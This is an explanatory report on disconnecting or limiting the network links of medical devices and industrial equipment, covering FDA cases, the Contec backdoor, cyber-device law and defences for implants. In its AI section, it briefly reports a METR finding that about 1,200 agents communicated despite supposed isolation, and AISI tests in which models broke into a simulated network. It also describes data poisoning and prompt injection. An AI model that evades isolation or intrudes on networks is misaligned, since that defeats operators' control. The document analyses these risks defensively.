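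On this account, Contec mistakenly chose a public internet address for a computer that was supposed to be inside the hospital. If a hospital set up its network differently from the manual, the monitor could send patient data to the internet or fetch software from whoever controlled that address.

Claroty's explanation is persuasive about intent, though it can't rule out a deliberate backdoor disguised as carelessness. CISA was not persuaded, and in February 2025 it added another weakness reported by Claroty, which it also classified as "hidden functionality". The disagreement may be partly about wording, since CISA applies the label to a function that bypasses the monitor's network settings, while Claroty was more concerned with whether Contec had meant any harm.

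The dispute over the backdoor barely affects the case for disconnecting the monitor, because an attacker can exploit a careless design as easily as a deliberate one. Claroty's researchers had shown this at a conference in 2022, when they faked a patient's vital signs and made a monitor unusable. They still wanted hospitals to prioritize fixing the problem. CISA's advisory also covers a separate programming error that could let an attacker run software on the monitor over the network without anyone pressing a button. That error would be a good reason to disconnect the monitor even if Claroty is entirely right about the backdoor.

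The dispute matters more to hospitals that want to keep the monitors connected. If the problem is only bad design, a hospital can reasonably block the two known addresses or ensure the data goes only to its own computer, as Claroty suggested. If Contec hid one function on purpose, there might be others that nobody has found, and blocking those addresses would be much less reassuring. A hospital that suspected this would also have little reason to trust a patch from Contec.

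CISA also found that the software could turn a disabled network connection back on when a user tried to update the monitor from its menu. Unplugging the network cable is therefore safer than disabling the connection in the settings, at least on a monitor with no wireless.

### Does the pattern hold?

| | Link at fault | What depended on it | Action | Time taken | What users lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
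| Symbiq pumps, 2015 | Hospital network | Drug library updates | Replace the pumps, and disconnect them until then | About a year from discovery to FDA advice | Network updates, then the pump itself |
| Medtronic programmers, 2018 | Internet update route | New software for programmers and implants | Close the route and use USB | 21 months from report to closure, then nearly 16 months closed | Online updates |
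| Conexus implants, 2019 | Radio | Home monitoring, alerts and programming | Keep using them, and patch | 10 months from warning to first patch, 26 to last release | No major function, but some models had no patch |
| Contec monitors, 2025 | Hospital network and internet | Viewing a patient from elsewhere | Unplug the cable, or stop using the monitor | Immediate advice, 5 months to the patch | Remote viewing, or the monitor itself |

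The four decisions suggest that regulators cut a link when the device can do its essential job without it, and keep the link when patient care depends on it.

Medtronic's programmers fit this rule well, since doctors could use them to program implants without the internet and updates could be installed by USB. The Symbiq pump also fits, but less well. It could still deliver drugs when disconnected, but disconnection made it harder to keep its drug library correct, and that library helps protect patients.

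Conexus fits the rule less well. A defibrillator can do its essential job without a radio, and the FDA kept the link because it valued what the radio added to that job. "Care" in the rule therefore has to include remote monitoring as well as treatment, which makes the rule too broad to predict much. Manufacturers rarely add a link to a medical device unless it helps with care in some way.

The Contec advice contradicts half of the rule. When care depended on remote viewing, the FDA told people to get a different monitor rather than keep the Contec monitor connected.

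How easily someone can replace the device seems to explain much of this. A hospital can bring in another bedside monitor, but replacing an implanted defibrillator requires surgery. Another FDA decision supports this explanation. In June 2019, three months after its Conexus notice, the agency recommended that patients with certain Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps switch to better-protected models. As with Conexus, an attacker would have had to be near the patient, but patients wear insulin pumps outside the body and can change them without surgery.

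The attacker's reach probably mattered as well. Someone could attack the Symbiq, the programmers and the Contec monitors over a network, possibly many at once, whereas a Conexus attacker had to get close to one patient at a time. But the Conexus implants were both the hardest devices to replace and the hardest to attack at scale, so the four cases alone can't show whether reach or difficulty of replacement mattered more. The insulin pumps suggest that difficulty of replacement did, but they are only one case.

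The FDA accepted disconnection where the device remained useful on its own. Where it did not, the FDA recommended a replacement if people could easily get one. When the alternative was surgery or the loss of monitoring, it kept the vulnerable link in use and relied on patches and the difficulty of an attack. The FDA did not state this as a policy in any of the notices, and such a small number of decisions could fit other rules too.

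Disconnecting was also faster than patching in these cases. Medtronic closed the update route to its programmers within a week of getting the FDA's approval, and anyone could unplug a Contec monitor on the day of the warning. Patching the Conexus implants took more than two years. If a device can work alone for a while, disconnecting it gives the manufacturer time to prepare a proper repair. Medtronic's programmers received one, but the Contec monitors never did.

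### What counts as a "cyber device"

US law now requires manufacturers to deal with some of these problems before a device goes on sale. Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it covers applications the FDA has received since 29 March 2023.

The section covers "cyber devices". According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a device must meet three conditions to be one:

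- It includes software that the manufacturer validated, installed or authorised.
- It has the ability to connect to the internet.
- It has technological characteristics, also validated, installed or authorised by the manufacturer, that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

Under the FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a device has the "ability" to connect if it can do so by any means, whether or not anyone intended it to. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile connections count, as do network sockets, serial ports and USB ports. A USB port counts even if technicians use it only briefly to service the device. The FDA also includes magnetic communication at close range, such as between an implant and the device that programs it.

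A device with its network switched off still counts as a cyber device because it keeps the ability to connect. A new defibrillator with its radio disabled, as Cheney's was, would still qualify if doctors could program it through a magnetic wand. The programmer at the other end of the wand may be online, and the Medtronic case showed how a weakness on that side could reach a patient.

The FDA's main argument for reading the law this way is that if a device can connect, someone may eventually connect it, whatever the manufacturer intended. It cites WannaCry, the malicious software that locked up hospital systems and medical devices around the world in 2017. The Contec monitor is another example, because its own software could turn a disabled connection back on.

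It is less clear whether the definition covers a device whose networking the manufacturer has permanently removed, as Contec did with its patch. If the socket is still there, the FDA could count it as a connector. Contec could reply that the socket can't connect to anything without working software. A device is certain to fall outside the definition only if it has no radio, magnetic coil or usable port, and such a device would be difficult to update.

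### What manufacturers now have to do

A company that wants to sell a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after the device goes on sale, including a way for outside researchers to report them. It must have processes that give reasonable assurance of security. It must also provide a software bill of materials, a list of all the device's software components, so hospitals can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects them.

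The law requires manufacturers to offer patches for known unacceptable weaknesses on a regular cycle that they can justify. They must patch critical weaknesses that could cause uncontrolled risks "as soon as possible", but the law sets no number of days. The FDA expects the cycle to depend largely on risk, so a networked surgical robot would normally get updates more often than a networked thermometer. It is unclear whether these requirements would have shortened the two years that Medtronic spent on Conexus, because validation and regulatory review would still have taken time.

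Section 524B also came too late for all four devices described here, because it doesn't apply to earlier applications. A manufacturer that changes an older cyber device has to meet the new requirements if the change needs FDA review. Otherwise, the device can stay in use for years under the weaker rules that applied when it went on sale.

The FDA's guidance is broader than the law, but it isn't binding. The FDA issued the current version on 3 February 2026, replacing one from June 2025 that already interpreted internet connection as broadly, as RAPS's *FDA replaces cybersecurity guidance for medical devices, again* reported. The guidance covers devices that contain software even if they have no connection, and it explicitly includes devices that contain AI. A simple thermometer with no connections may need few security controls, but it needs many more if a machine uses its readings to control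 something safety-critical.

The FDA asks manufacturers to show how a device does five things:

- It checks that data and commands are genuine.
- It limits who may do what.
- It stays available when people need it.
- It keeps data confidential.
- It can receive updates and patches securely and promptly.

Disconnecting a device helps with some of these goals and works against others. With no network, a stranger has fewer ways to send a false command or read private data. But patches will probably arrive later, and any function that depended on the network will stop working. The FDA also wants manufacturers to consider the whole system around the device. One of its examples is a ward where all the bedside monitors restart at once and there aren't enough staff to watch every patient in person. A hospital that unplugged all its Contec monitors on the same afternoon might have had a milder version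 of that problem.

The guidance also warns manufacturers not to create a new safety risk while controlling a security risk, or the reverse. The FDA's own Symbiq advice shows why this is difficult. The security measure it recommended made dosing errors more likely, and the agency could only warn hospitals to be careful.

The FDA asks manufacturers to describe, in the device's instructions, the features that protect its critical functions, such as a backup mode and the ability to disable ports or communications. This is the most relevant request for a manufacturer that wants its device to work without a connection. The FDA also asks manufacturers to say when security support will end, if they know. A hospital with this information could plan a disconnection instead of finding out what stops working only after disconnecting the device.

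### The European approach

The European Union has no separate category of cyber device. Its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sets general safety requirements for all medical devices. Manufacturers must take information security into account when they develop software, state what security measures the device needs around it, and protect the device as far as possible against unauthorised access that could stop it from working as intended. These duties apply whether or not the device can connect to the internet. The American law is more specific about what manufacturers must submit, particularly the list of software components.

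In the Conexus case, European patients got much the same advice as Americans. The Dutch health inspectorate published Medtronic's *Conexus Telemetry and Monitoring Accessories* (2019) with a recommendation from both Medtronic and the FDA to keep using the devices as prescribed. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, published Medtronic's notices about the programmers. Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice Software Distribution Network & Associated Programmers* (2020) told clinics there they could safely reconnect their programmers to the internet.

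## Dangers that remain after a link is cut

In all four of the FDA's cases, the main fear was that an outsider would use a connection to interfere with a device. Cutting the connection can stop that. But a device can also hurt people without any connection, so before disconnecting one, its owner should ask whether the feared harm would come through the connection.

A simple test of whether a danger would remain is to imagine the link gone and trace the harm from its cause to the person it would hurt. A forged radio command could not reach a defibrillator with no radio, but the defibrillator could still deliver a mistaken shock through its lead.

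### Wrong decisions inside the device

Doctors call a defibrillator's shock inappropriate if the device was responding to something other than a dangerous rhythm in the heart's lower chambers. Frodi, Diederichsen and colleagues (2024), in *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy*, followed 2,998 patients who received their first defibrillator at a Copenhagen hospital between 2010 and 2020. Over a median of 4.3 years, 12.1% had at least one appropriate shock and 2.7% at least one inappropriate shock. The most common cause of inappropriate shocks was atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm. Both start in the upper chambers but can make the whole heart beat fast enough to trigger a shock.

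That is about one patient with a first inappropriate shock for every 200 patient-years. The illustrative upper limit for radio attacks was about one per 17,000 patient-years, even if 99 in 100 went unnoticed. On those figures, the device's own mistakes are at least 80 times as common as attacks. These mistakes are usually less dangerous than an attack by someone trying to kill, but *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* describes the shocks as highly distressing and cites a trial in which patients who had one were twice as likely to die. The shocks may have contributed to those deaths, or the patients may have had sicker hearts.

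Better settings have made these mistakes rarer. Early trials reported inappropriate shocks in 13% to 17% of patients, according to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, while a later study of devices with improved detection and programming found a rate of 1.9% a year. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* describes a similar fall after doctors raised the heart rate that triggers treatment and made the devices wait longer before delivering it. Still, 22% of the children in that study had an inappropriate shock at some point.

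Doctors need an inbound link to change a defibrillator's settings. Frodi's team had treatment records for 26 patients whose first inappropriate shock came after the start of 2017, and doctors reprogrammed the defibrillators of 15 of them. If those devices had had no links at all, not even the short-range one for a wand, the faulty settings would have stayed in place and the doctors would have had to try drugs or surgery instead.

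These figures show how much harm a device can cause on its own, but not whether a learned model would do better or worse, because defibrillators have mostly used rules written by engineers to recognise heart rhythms.

Learned models make similar mistakes. Mitra and colleagues cite a 2024 report to the FDA about an implanted heart monitor whose AI had dismissed an episode of atrial fibrillation as false. The monitor can't give a shock, so the danger was that a doctor would not hear about the episode. This harm does travel through a link, because the mistake affects what reaches the clinic. But cutting the link would make things worse, since the doctor would then not hear about any episodes. Before cutting a link like this, the owner has to ask whether the patient would be better off with no data than with data that is sometimes wrong.

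### Faults that arrive with the device

A device may already be faulty, or someone may have tampered with it, before its owner switches it on. With AI, the tampering can happen during training. In data poisoning, someone alters the examples a model learns from so that it later responds wrongly. If an attacker relabelled recordings of one dangerous heart rhythm as harmless, a defibrillator using the resulting model might fail to treat that rhythm, and the attacker would never need to contact the device.

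Mitra and colleagues note that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices lists data poisoning as a threat. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA and eight other agencies from the United States and allied countries, warns that data poisoning can also happen by accident. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps in a waterworks.

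Tampering can also happen in a factory. ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned company, makes about 80% of the cranes that load and unload ships at American ports. U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command's *CTIME Chinese Cranes Special Edition* (2025) says that the parts come from several countries and that workers in China often assemble and configure them before shipping. The Coast Guard sees a potential for tampering because Chinese state-owned companies have to cooperate with their government, but this doesn't show that anyone has sabotaged a crane.

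Disconnecting a tampered device disables a hidden function that needs a command from outside or sends data out, as the Contec monitor's did. It does not stop a function that starts on a certain date or when the sensors pick up a certain pattern.

The owner usually can't tell whether the AI has an accidental flaw, a deliberate one, or neither. Testing before installation is good at catching accidental flaws, which tend to show up in ordinary use. It is less reliable at catching sabotage, because a saboteur can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try.

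### False signals at the sensors

A defibrillator must sense the heart, and it does so through leads, long wires that can also pick up electrical signals from elsewhere. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World (2021)* points out that the leads were not designed to receive radio signals, but they can do so anyway. Removing the implant's radio does not prevent this, because the false signal comes in through the leads.

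In a 2013 study, Denis Foo Kune, Kevin Fu and colleagues tested whether deliberate interference could disrupt heart implants. According to USSLab's *Ghost Talk*, it could stop an implant from pacing, or make it deliver shocks, from one to two metres away in open air. When the team put the devices and leads in a salt-water bath, which is more like a human body, the distance fell to about 5 centimetres, so an attacker would have to be almost touching the patient. The result is a good reason to design better filters, but most patients have little cause to worry about it.

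Accidental interference is a more realistic problem. In *Subcutaneous versus transvenous implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*, Muhammad, Jamileh and colleagues (2026) reviewed trials comparing defibrillators with leads that run through a vein into the heart and defibrillators with a lead just under the skin. After four years, the risk of a first inappropriate shock was 6.3% with the through-the-vein type and 9.6% with the under-the-skin type. Outside interference and signals from the patient's own muscles caused inappropriate shocks about eight times as often in the under-the-skin type, but this estimate is very imprecise, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 36. The under-the-skin type does cause fewer problems with the leads.

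A newer type of defibrillator, which also keeps its lead outside the heart and veins, has the same problem. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* estimates that 7.1% of patients had an inappropriate shock within a year. Signals from outside the heart caused 30 of the 74 recorded episodes. These figures give some support to the view that interference was a more likely threat to Cheney's implant than a hacker.

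A learned model also depends on its inputs, and a bad reading may well lead it to make a bad decision whether or not it is online. Mitra's team found more than 1,460 reports of adverse events involving medical devices with machine learning between 2015 and 2024. About 61% of the reported problems involved poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or a condition that the device had missed. The largest group concerned poor-quality images, so the figure applies more to scanners than to implants, and the team doesn't claim that the models caused the problems.

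CISA recommends training plant staff to check an AI's output against other sensors, or against what they can see and hear. If one of those sensors is somewhere else, the device needs a link to reach it, and cutting that link could make a false reading harder to catch.

### What people carry in

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, is the best-known attack on equipment that had no internet connection. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Investigators generally believe it reached the plant's control computers on removable media such as a USB stick, possibly carried by someone who didn't know it was there. Many experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

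Disconnection did not protect Natanz from Stuxnet, but it probably made the attack much harder. The attackers had to get their program carried inside, and it had to work without further instructions. Few groups could have managed that in 2010. A hospital or a small waterworks is unlikely to face an enemy with the same resources and patience, so Stuxnet is a poor reason not to disconnect, though a disconnected machine is still not safe from every attacker.

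Disconnecting a machine can increase the use of removable media, because people have to carry in data that used to arrive over a network. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify*, a guide to isolating essential systems, lists infected removable media among the risks of isolation. It adds that the computers operators use to scan the media for malicious software may also stop receiving updates. Without updates, those scanners become less likely to recognise new threats the longer a plant stays isolated.

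After a link is cut, people may have to update the device by hand. Clinics with Medtronic programmers made this change on a small scale in 2018, when USB sticks replaced online updates. People can make mistakes during manual updates, which was the FDA's concern with Symbiq pumps.

### Links nobody recorded

An owner can cut only the links they know about. Unplugging the network cable, for example, would not have disconnected the unauthorised wireless versions of the Contec monitor.

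Solar equipment has raised a similar worry. *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes a Reuters report that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters, which convert solar panels' output into usable power. They had also found mobile radios in some batteries. Such a radio has its own connection to the outside, so it could bypass a firewall that guards the owner's network.

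In August 2025 the US Federal Highway Administration warned that solar-powered roadside equipment might contain hidden radios. TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025) reported that officials wanted people to scan chargers, weather stations and traffic cameras for these radios. But the public evidence is thin. Reuters couldn't establish how many inverters and batteries experts had examined, and pv magazine noted that the highway warning did not specify which equipment was suspect.

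The evidence about port cranes is firmer. The House Select Committee on China described mobile modems on crane parts at one American port and a modem in a server room at another. According to The Record's *Chinese-made port cranes in US included 'backdoor' modems, House report says*, the ports had not asked for the modems and the contracts didn't mention them. The Republican-led report called them a serious security weakness, but also said they were meant to collect data on how the equipment was used.

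ZPMC denied installing the modems. The Watch's *Congressional panels find risk with PRC-linked cranes in U.S. ports* reported that the congressional report said the company probably had, but acknowledged that this was unclear. The American Association of Port Authorities said it knew of no security breach caused by the cranes. The modems may have been there only for maintenance, but a port that thought it had disconnected its cranes would still have been wrong, because the modems provided a way in.

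AI may make unrecorded links more common. CISA says that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need the internet to work, and that owners can be unaware of functions that connect to the outside if the vendor doesn't disclose them. A factory could therefore gain such a link by replacing an old controller with a newer model.

### What the AI itself might do

An AI can fail, or an outsider can misuse it. Some people also worry that it might take harmful actions of its own, such as interfering with other computers. The protection that disconnection offers against this depends on what kind of model the device contains.

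A heart-rhythm classifier is a narrow model that takes in a few seconds of electrical signal and produces one of a few labels, such as "atrial fibrillation" or "normal". In a defibrillator, a wrong label could cause an unneeded shock. But the classifier can't write a program or search a network for other machines, and nothing in its training would have taught it how. There may be very good reasons to disconnect the device, but it doesn't need to be disconnected to protect the outside world from the classifier.

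A general model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can follow a wide range of instructions, write software and carry out plans with many steps. If one runs a robot or a plant and can also reach the office network, its mistakes could spread well beyond the equipment it controls. Someone could also mislead it by hiding instructions in a document that it reads, which is known as prompt injection. The AISI tests described earlier showed that the strongest models can break into a simulated company network when their safeguards are off. Limiting what such a model can reach from inside a plant makes sense even if no outsider attacks.

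In December 2025, CISA and its partners described a division of labour that kept most general models away from machinery. Narrow predictive models typically worked close to the equipment, for example to spot early signs of a fault, while language models typically worked in business systems, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies said that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings, mainly because they may be unreliable and can make up information. Models have improved a good deal since then, which weakens the reliability objection. But the improvement also lets a general model do more damage if it goes wrong, which strengthens the case for limiting its reach.

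Cutting a device's outside links limits what its AI model can affect elsewhere, but the model still controls the equipment it runs. Suppose a general model controls the cooling system of a chemical plant. If the owner disconnects the plant from the internet, the model can no longer send data out or affect another site, and strangers can no longer send it instructions. It can still close the cooling valve. The only link whose removal would prevent this is the one between the model and the valve, and without that link the AI could not run the cooling.

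A robot is an even clearer case, because the connection between its model and its motors may be a few centimetres of wire inside the machine. Changes to the factory's network won't stop the arm from swinging into someone. A fence, or a speed limit in separate hardware that the model can't change, might prevent that.

CISA recommends caution with any AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can get worse before the operators notice it. The agency wants people to approve important actions and the plant to switch back to ordinary automation if the AI's output goes outside safe limits. These measures limit the model's control of the equipment, so they help whether or not the plant is online. Disconnection can even make supervision harder. If the engineers who understand the model work in another city, they may need the link to notice a problem and stop it.

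When the concern is what a model can reach, the owner also has to check that the model is actually isolated. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 AI agents communicated with one another during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, even though they were supposed to be isolated from each other. The Australian guide advises operators to keep checking for as long as the isolation lasts.

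## Ways to limit a link without removing it

An owner who needs a link can often keep it and make it much harder to misuse. The options range from taking out the radio to moving the device onto a smaller network. They differ in what they stop, what they cost, and who can reverse them, which matters because an attacker may try to.

Before choosing how to limit a link, the owner has to know what it is for. On 15 January, the NCSC and agencies from six other countries published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (NCSC, 2026), which covers connections to industrial equipment. Under these principles, the owner records the reason for every connection, what it should achieve, how much risk is acceptable, what damage a break-in could do, and which senior person answers for it. The owner also records whether the equipment would come to depend on an outside service. This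 dependence is easy to overlook because a link may start as a convenience and become necessary once staff forget how to work without it.

The agencies describe the principles as goals, not minimum requirements. They wrote the principles for factories and utilities, but most of the measures have a medical equivalent. The table lists the main options, roughly from most to least severe.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost | Who can reverse it |
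|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hardware | All use of that link | Other links, and faults inside the device | Everything the link did | Someone who can open the device, or a surgeon for an implant |
| Disable it in software | Normal use of the link | Software that turns it back on | Everything the link did | Whoever can change the software, unless the change is permanent |
| Block traffic in the network | Attacks that cross that network | Nearby attacks, and the flaw itself | Little, if nothing useful took the blocked route | Whoever runs the network |
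| Require closeness or contact | Attacks from a distance | Anyone who gets close, or controls equipment that is | Changing settings with nobody beside the patient | Usually the manufacturer |
| Open the link for set periods | Attacks at other times | Attacks while it is open | Delay when a fault comes at the wrong time | Whoever controls the schedule |
| Allow outbound data only | Commands and files from outside | Leaks and false reports | Remote control and online updates | Someone on site, if hardware sets the direction |
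| Accept only fixed commands | Everything not on the list | Harmful use of a permitted command | New functions need a new list | Whoever can change the firmware or filter |
| Use a separate network segment | Spread from the rest of the network | Attacks from inside the segment | Equipment and upkeep | Network staff, or an intruder with their access |

### Removing or disabling the hardware

Removing the hardware is the most dependable measure, because nobody can switch on a radio the device doesn't have, but it is the least practical for a device already in use. In *Step 3. Apply mitigations to reduce the likelihood of compromise*, NHS Digital advises English hospitals that a medical device can be made fully stand-alone only if its applications don't need a network. It also warns them not to alter USB ports without the manufacturer's approval, since engineers may need the ports for maintenance.

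Disabling a link in software is much easier than removing it. In April 2018 Abbott offered an update for its radio-equipped defibrillators, but some of them couldn't accept it. Doctors could disable radio communication in those devices, according to the review *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*. A worried patient could therefore have the radio turned off without surgery, an option that patients with Medtronic's Conexus implants did not have a year later.

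If a device's connection is turned off in software, other software may be able to turn it back on. The Contec patient monitor, for example, could re-enable its own network connection until a patch removed its networking altogether.

### Blocking traffic in the network: the 2015 Jeep recall

A network operator can refuse to carry certain traffic to a device without touching the device. The best example comes from cars.

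Security researchers Chris Valasek and Charlie Miller found a way into the entertainment system of several Jeep, Dodge, Ram and Chrysler models over Sprint's mobile network. ICS-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability* explains that the system accepted connections without checking who was making them and had direct access to the vehicle's controls. An intruder could have affected the brakes and steering.

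The manufacturer, the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, had known about a potential weakness since January 2014, when an outside company tested the system. According to the chronology that FCA US (2015) gave to regulators, someone had unintentionally left a communications port open. The company began correcting new vehicles in July 2014 but did not release software for all affected vehicles until 16 July 2015. Sprint then blocked the port on its network, testing the change in one market on 22 July and extending it nationwide on 23 July. Owners didn't have to do anything, and no services were interrupted.

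The 1,416,903 recalled vehicles still needed new software. One reason, according to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), was that an attacker within about 30 metres could use short-range wireless, which did not pass through Sprint's network. The company said this affected only the roughly 3% of owners who subscribed to a mobile hotspot, but 3% of the recall is more than 42,000 vehicles. ICS-CERT gave the more general reason that the software in every car remained vulnerable until someone patched it. An unpatched car was safe from long-range attack only while Sprint kept the block in place.

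Sprint's block was much faster than the repair. In its first quarterly report, from October 2015, FCA US counted 537,305 vehicles (38%) as dealt with. The count reached 1,397,612 (almost 99%) only in July 2017, according to the company's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). Sprint's block was therefore protecting nearly 880,000 unrepaired vehicles at the time of the first report.

The carrier's block also protected cars that nobody knew were vulnerable. FCA US confirmed on 3 August that some Jeep Renegades had the same problem, and the block already covered them. Closing a route affects every device that uses it, so a carrier doesn't need to know which models are vulnerable, as a manufacturer must in order to patch them.

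The company posted USB sticks to owners so they could install the repair software themselves. ICS-CERT was advising drivers at the time not to plug in media of unknown origin, so owners had to decide whether the stick was genuine.

The Jeep block caused so little disruption because the open port was a mistake and no service relied on it. A hospital that blocked all traffic to its Symbiq pumps would have lost drug library updates, which used the same network an attacker would. Network blocking works best when dangerous traffic is easy to tell apart from useful traffic.

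### Why a strict lock can kill

Many proposals for implants would have the device accept commands only from equipment that is touching the patient or nearly touching. Matthew Green thought that St. Jude's defibrillators should have had this requirement.

A password could delay emergency care, even if it seems simpler. If someone with an implanted defibrillator collapses on holiday and is taken to a hospital that has never seen them, the staff may need to read the implant or change its settings immediately, while the password is at a clinic in another country. In *They Can Hear Your Heartbeats*, Gollakota, Hassanieh and colleagues (2011) add that the patient may be unconscious, or the system storing the password may be damaged. They warn that failing to adjust or disable an implant in an emergency could be fatal.

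Giving every hospital the password would solve this problem, but a secret held in thousands of places will probably leak, and replacing it would mean updating every implant and every programmer. Websites avoid sharing one secret by using certificates, which trusted authorities issue to prove a computer's identity. Rostami, Burleson and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing Security and Utility in Medical Devices?*, thought that running such a system for all the world's medical programmers would probably be impractical.

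A lock could easily do more harm than good. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an unfamiliar hospital urgently needs access to an implant once in every 500 patient-years, and the lock keeps the staff out one time in 20. That is one lock-out per 10,000 patient-years. The earlier illustrative limit for radio attacks was one per 17,000 patient-years, even assuming that 99 in 100 attacks went unnoticed. Not every lock-out or attack would kill, but the lock would have to be extremely reliable to be worth having for an ordinary patient.

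Hospitals face the same problem with medical records and handle it with "break-glass" access, which lets a doctor override the normal controls in an emergency. Davy Preuveneers, a security specialist at KU Leuven, described the approach to Zorz as "allow first, audit afterwards" in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (2026). The NCSC also accepts emergency overrides in industry, provided any attempt to use one sets off the highest level of alarm.

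Auditing access afterwards works less well for implants than for medical records. A hospital can discipline someone caught opening a record without a good reason, but that wouldn't undo a shock from an implant, and many implants keep too little information about who contacted them for an audit to be much use. Physical closeness to the patient is a better test because emergency staff, who are already touching the patient, pass it automatically. A stranger who tried to touch the patient would usually attract attention.

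### The 2008 defences that use no battery power

Dan Halperin and colleagues, who published the first attack on a defibrillator, proposed three defences in the same paper. All three run on energy collected from the incoming radio signal instead of the implant's battery. The battery has to last for years, and an attacker could drain it with repeated requests if the security checks used its power.

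The simplest defence is an alarm, a small buzzer that sounds when someone contacts the implant by radio. The team tested a prototype under a centimetre of bacon, with minced beef beneath it, to imitate a human chest. They measured 84 decibels at the surface and could easily hear it from a metre away. The alarm's main advantage is that it can't lock out a hospital. But it can't stop an attack, so it helps only if the patient is awake, notices it, and can move away or get help. The team suggested vibration for people with poor hearing.

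Another defence makes the programmer prove that it holds a secret key before the implant turns on its main radio. The prototype reliably ran a simplified version of this check on harvested energy. However, every genuine programmer would hold the same master key, so one leak could undermine the whole system. The team suggested keeping the key in protected hardware but did not solve the wider problem of managing it.

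The last proposal suits emergencies best, because the hospital doesn't need to know anything in advance. The implant generates a random key and sends it through the body as sound, which a microphone pressed against the skin can pick up. The implant and the programmer then use the key to protect their radio communication. Sending a key took 0.4 seconds. The patient could feel the vibration, so it would be hard to trigger a key exchange secretly. With the microphone off the skin, the sound was too faint for the team's meter to detect.

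Rostami and colleagues objected that the sound source has to be about a centimetre below the skin, and thought this ruled out defibrillators. Halperin's team had taken a centimetre as the standard depth for a defibrillator, so the objection seems stronger for implants deeper in the body. Both teams raised a better objection, that nobody had properly studied how well an eavesdropper could pick up the key.

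Halperin's team did not put any of the three designs into a working implant, and said manufacturers should not treat them as finished. They are best read as evidence that security doesn't have to drain an implant's battery.

### Other ways to prove closeness

Later researchers looked for better signals than audible sound. In *Proximity-based Access Control for Implantable Medical Devices*, Rasmussen, Castelluccia and colleagues used ultrasound to measure how far away the other device was. Sound takes about three milliseconds to cross a metre of air, and a distant device can't make it arrive sooner, so the implant can time the exchange and refuse any device that is too far away. The method measured distance accurately in a simulated patient. Rostami and colleagues pointed out that it needs shielding against radio signals, generally uses more power than radio, and belongs to a family of methods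 whose security has often proved fragile.

*Securing Implantable Medical Devices Using Ultrasound Waves* (2021) describes a version that works only on contact and doesn't need to collect energy. In its security tests, an attacker could not listen in or insert messages even from a few millimetres away. The design was a proof of concept and had not yet been built into a real implant.

The heartbeat can also serve as a key. The time between beats varies slightly and unpredictably, and is the same wherever on the body it is measured, so an implant and a programmer touching the patient can both measure it and derive the same secret. In practice the two readings differ a little, and correcting the differences can leak information. Rostami's team found a flaw in one such scheme that cut the effective length of its key from 129 bits to 86. Each lost bit halves the number of possible keys, so an attacker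 would have about nine trillion times fewer to try. An 86-bit key is still long, but it gives far less protection than the designers had promised.

Small electrical currents through the body are another possibility, though perhaps too slow to be practical. One estimate put the guaranteed minimum rate at 0.469 bits an hour, at which a 128-bit key would take more than 11 days.

Rostami and colleagues concluded in 2013 that none of the proposals balanced security and usefulness in a fully satisfactory way. More than a decade later, *Using Vibration for Secure Pairing With Implantable Medical Devices* reported that many implants on the market still severely lacked effective security.

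A closeness requirement also can't establish who controls the programmer, however good the sensors are. When a Biotronik specialist adjusts an implant over the internet, the programmer is beside the patient and would pass any test of distance. A programmer in the same place that someone had taken over remotely would pass too. The requirement would therefore have done little about the weaknesses that Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts found in Medtronic's programmers.

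### A shield worn outside the body

All the measures for implants described so far have to be built into the device, so they don't help people who already have an implant. Gollakota's team tried to protect existing implants with a separate radio, called a shield, that a patient might wear as a necklace or brooch. The shield blocks messages between the implant and anyone else by transmitting radio noise over them. It can cancel its own noise, so it can still receive the implant's data and pass it, encrypted, to an authorised programmer.

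The team tested a prototype with two Medtronic implants, the Virtuoso and the Concerto. With no shield, the implants responded to unauthorised commands from more than 14 metres away, even when the attacker had no clear line of sight. With the shield on and the attacker transmitting at the same power as the shield, they did not respond at 20 centimetres. Eavesdroppers did no better than guessing at the implant's messages, and the shield lost only 0.2% of them.

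An attacker with 100 times the shield's power could still succeed, but only with a clear line of sight and from less than 5 metres away, compared with 27 metres without the shield. The shield always detected these attempts and raised an alarm.

These distances are well beyond the 16 feet (about 5 metres) Medtronic gave as Conexus's design range. They make Jonathan Reiner's fear of "someone downstairs" more plausible than the design range suggests, although the attacker would still have needed to act while the radio was active.

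In an emergency, staff can take the shield off or turn it off, and the implant works as it did before. This is much better than being locked out by a forgotten password. However, the patient has no protection after losing the shield, letting its battery run down or forgetting to wear it, and an attacker within reach can pull it off. Transmitting noise over other people's signals may also be illegal, depending on the country and frequency, and Rostami and colleagues worried that it could disrupt other equipment.

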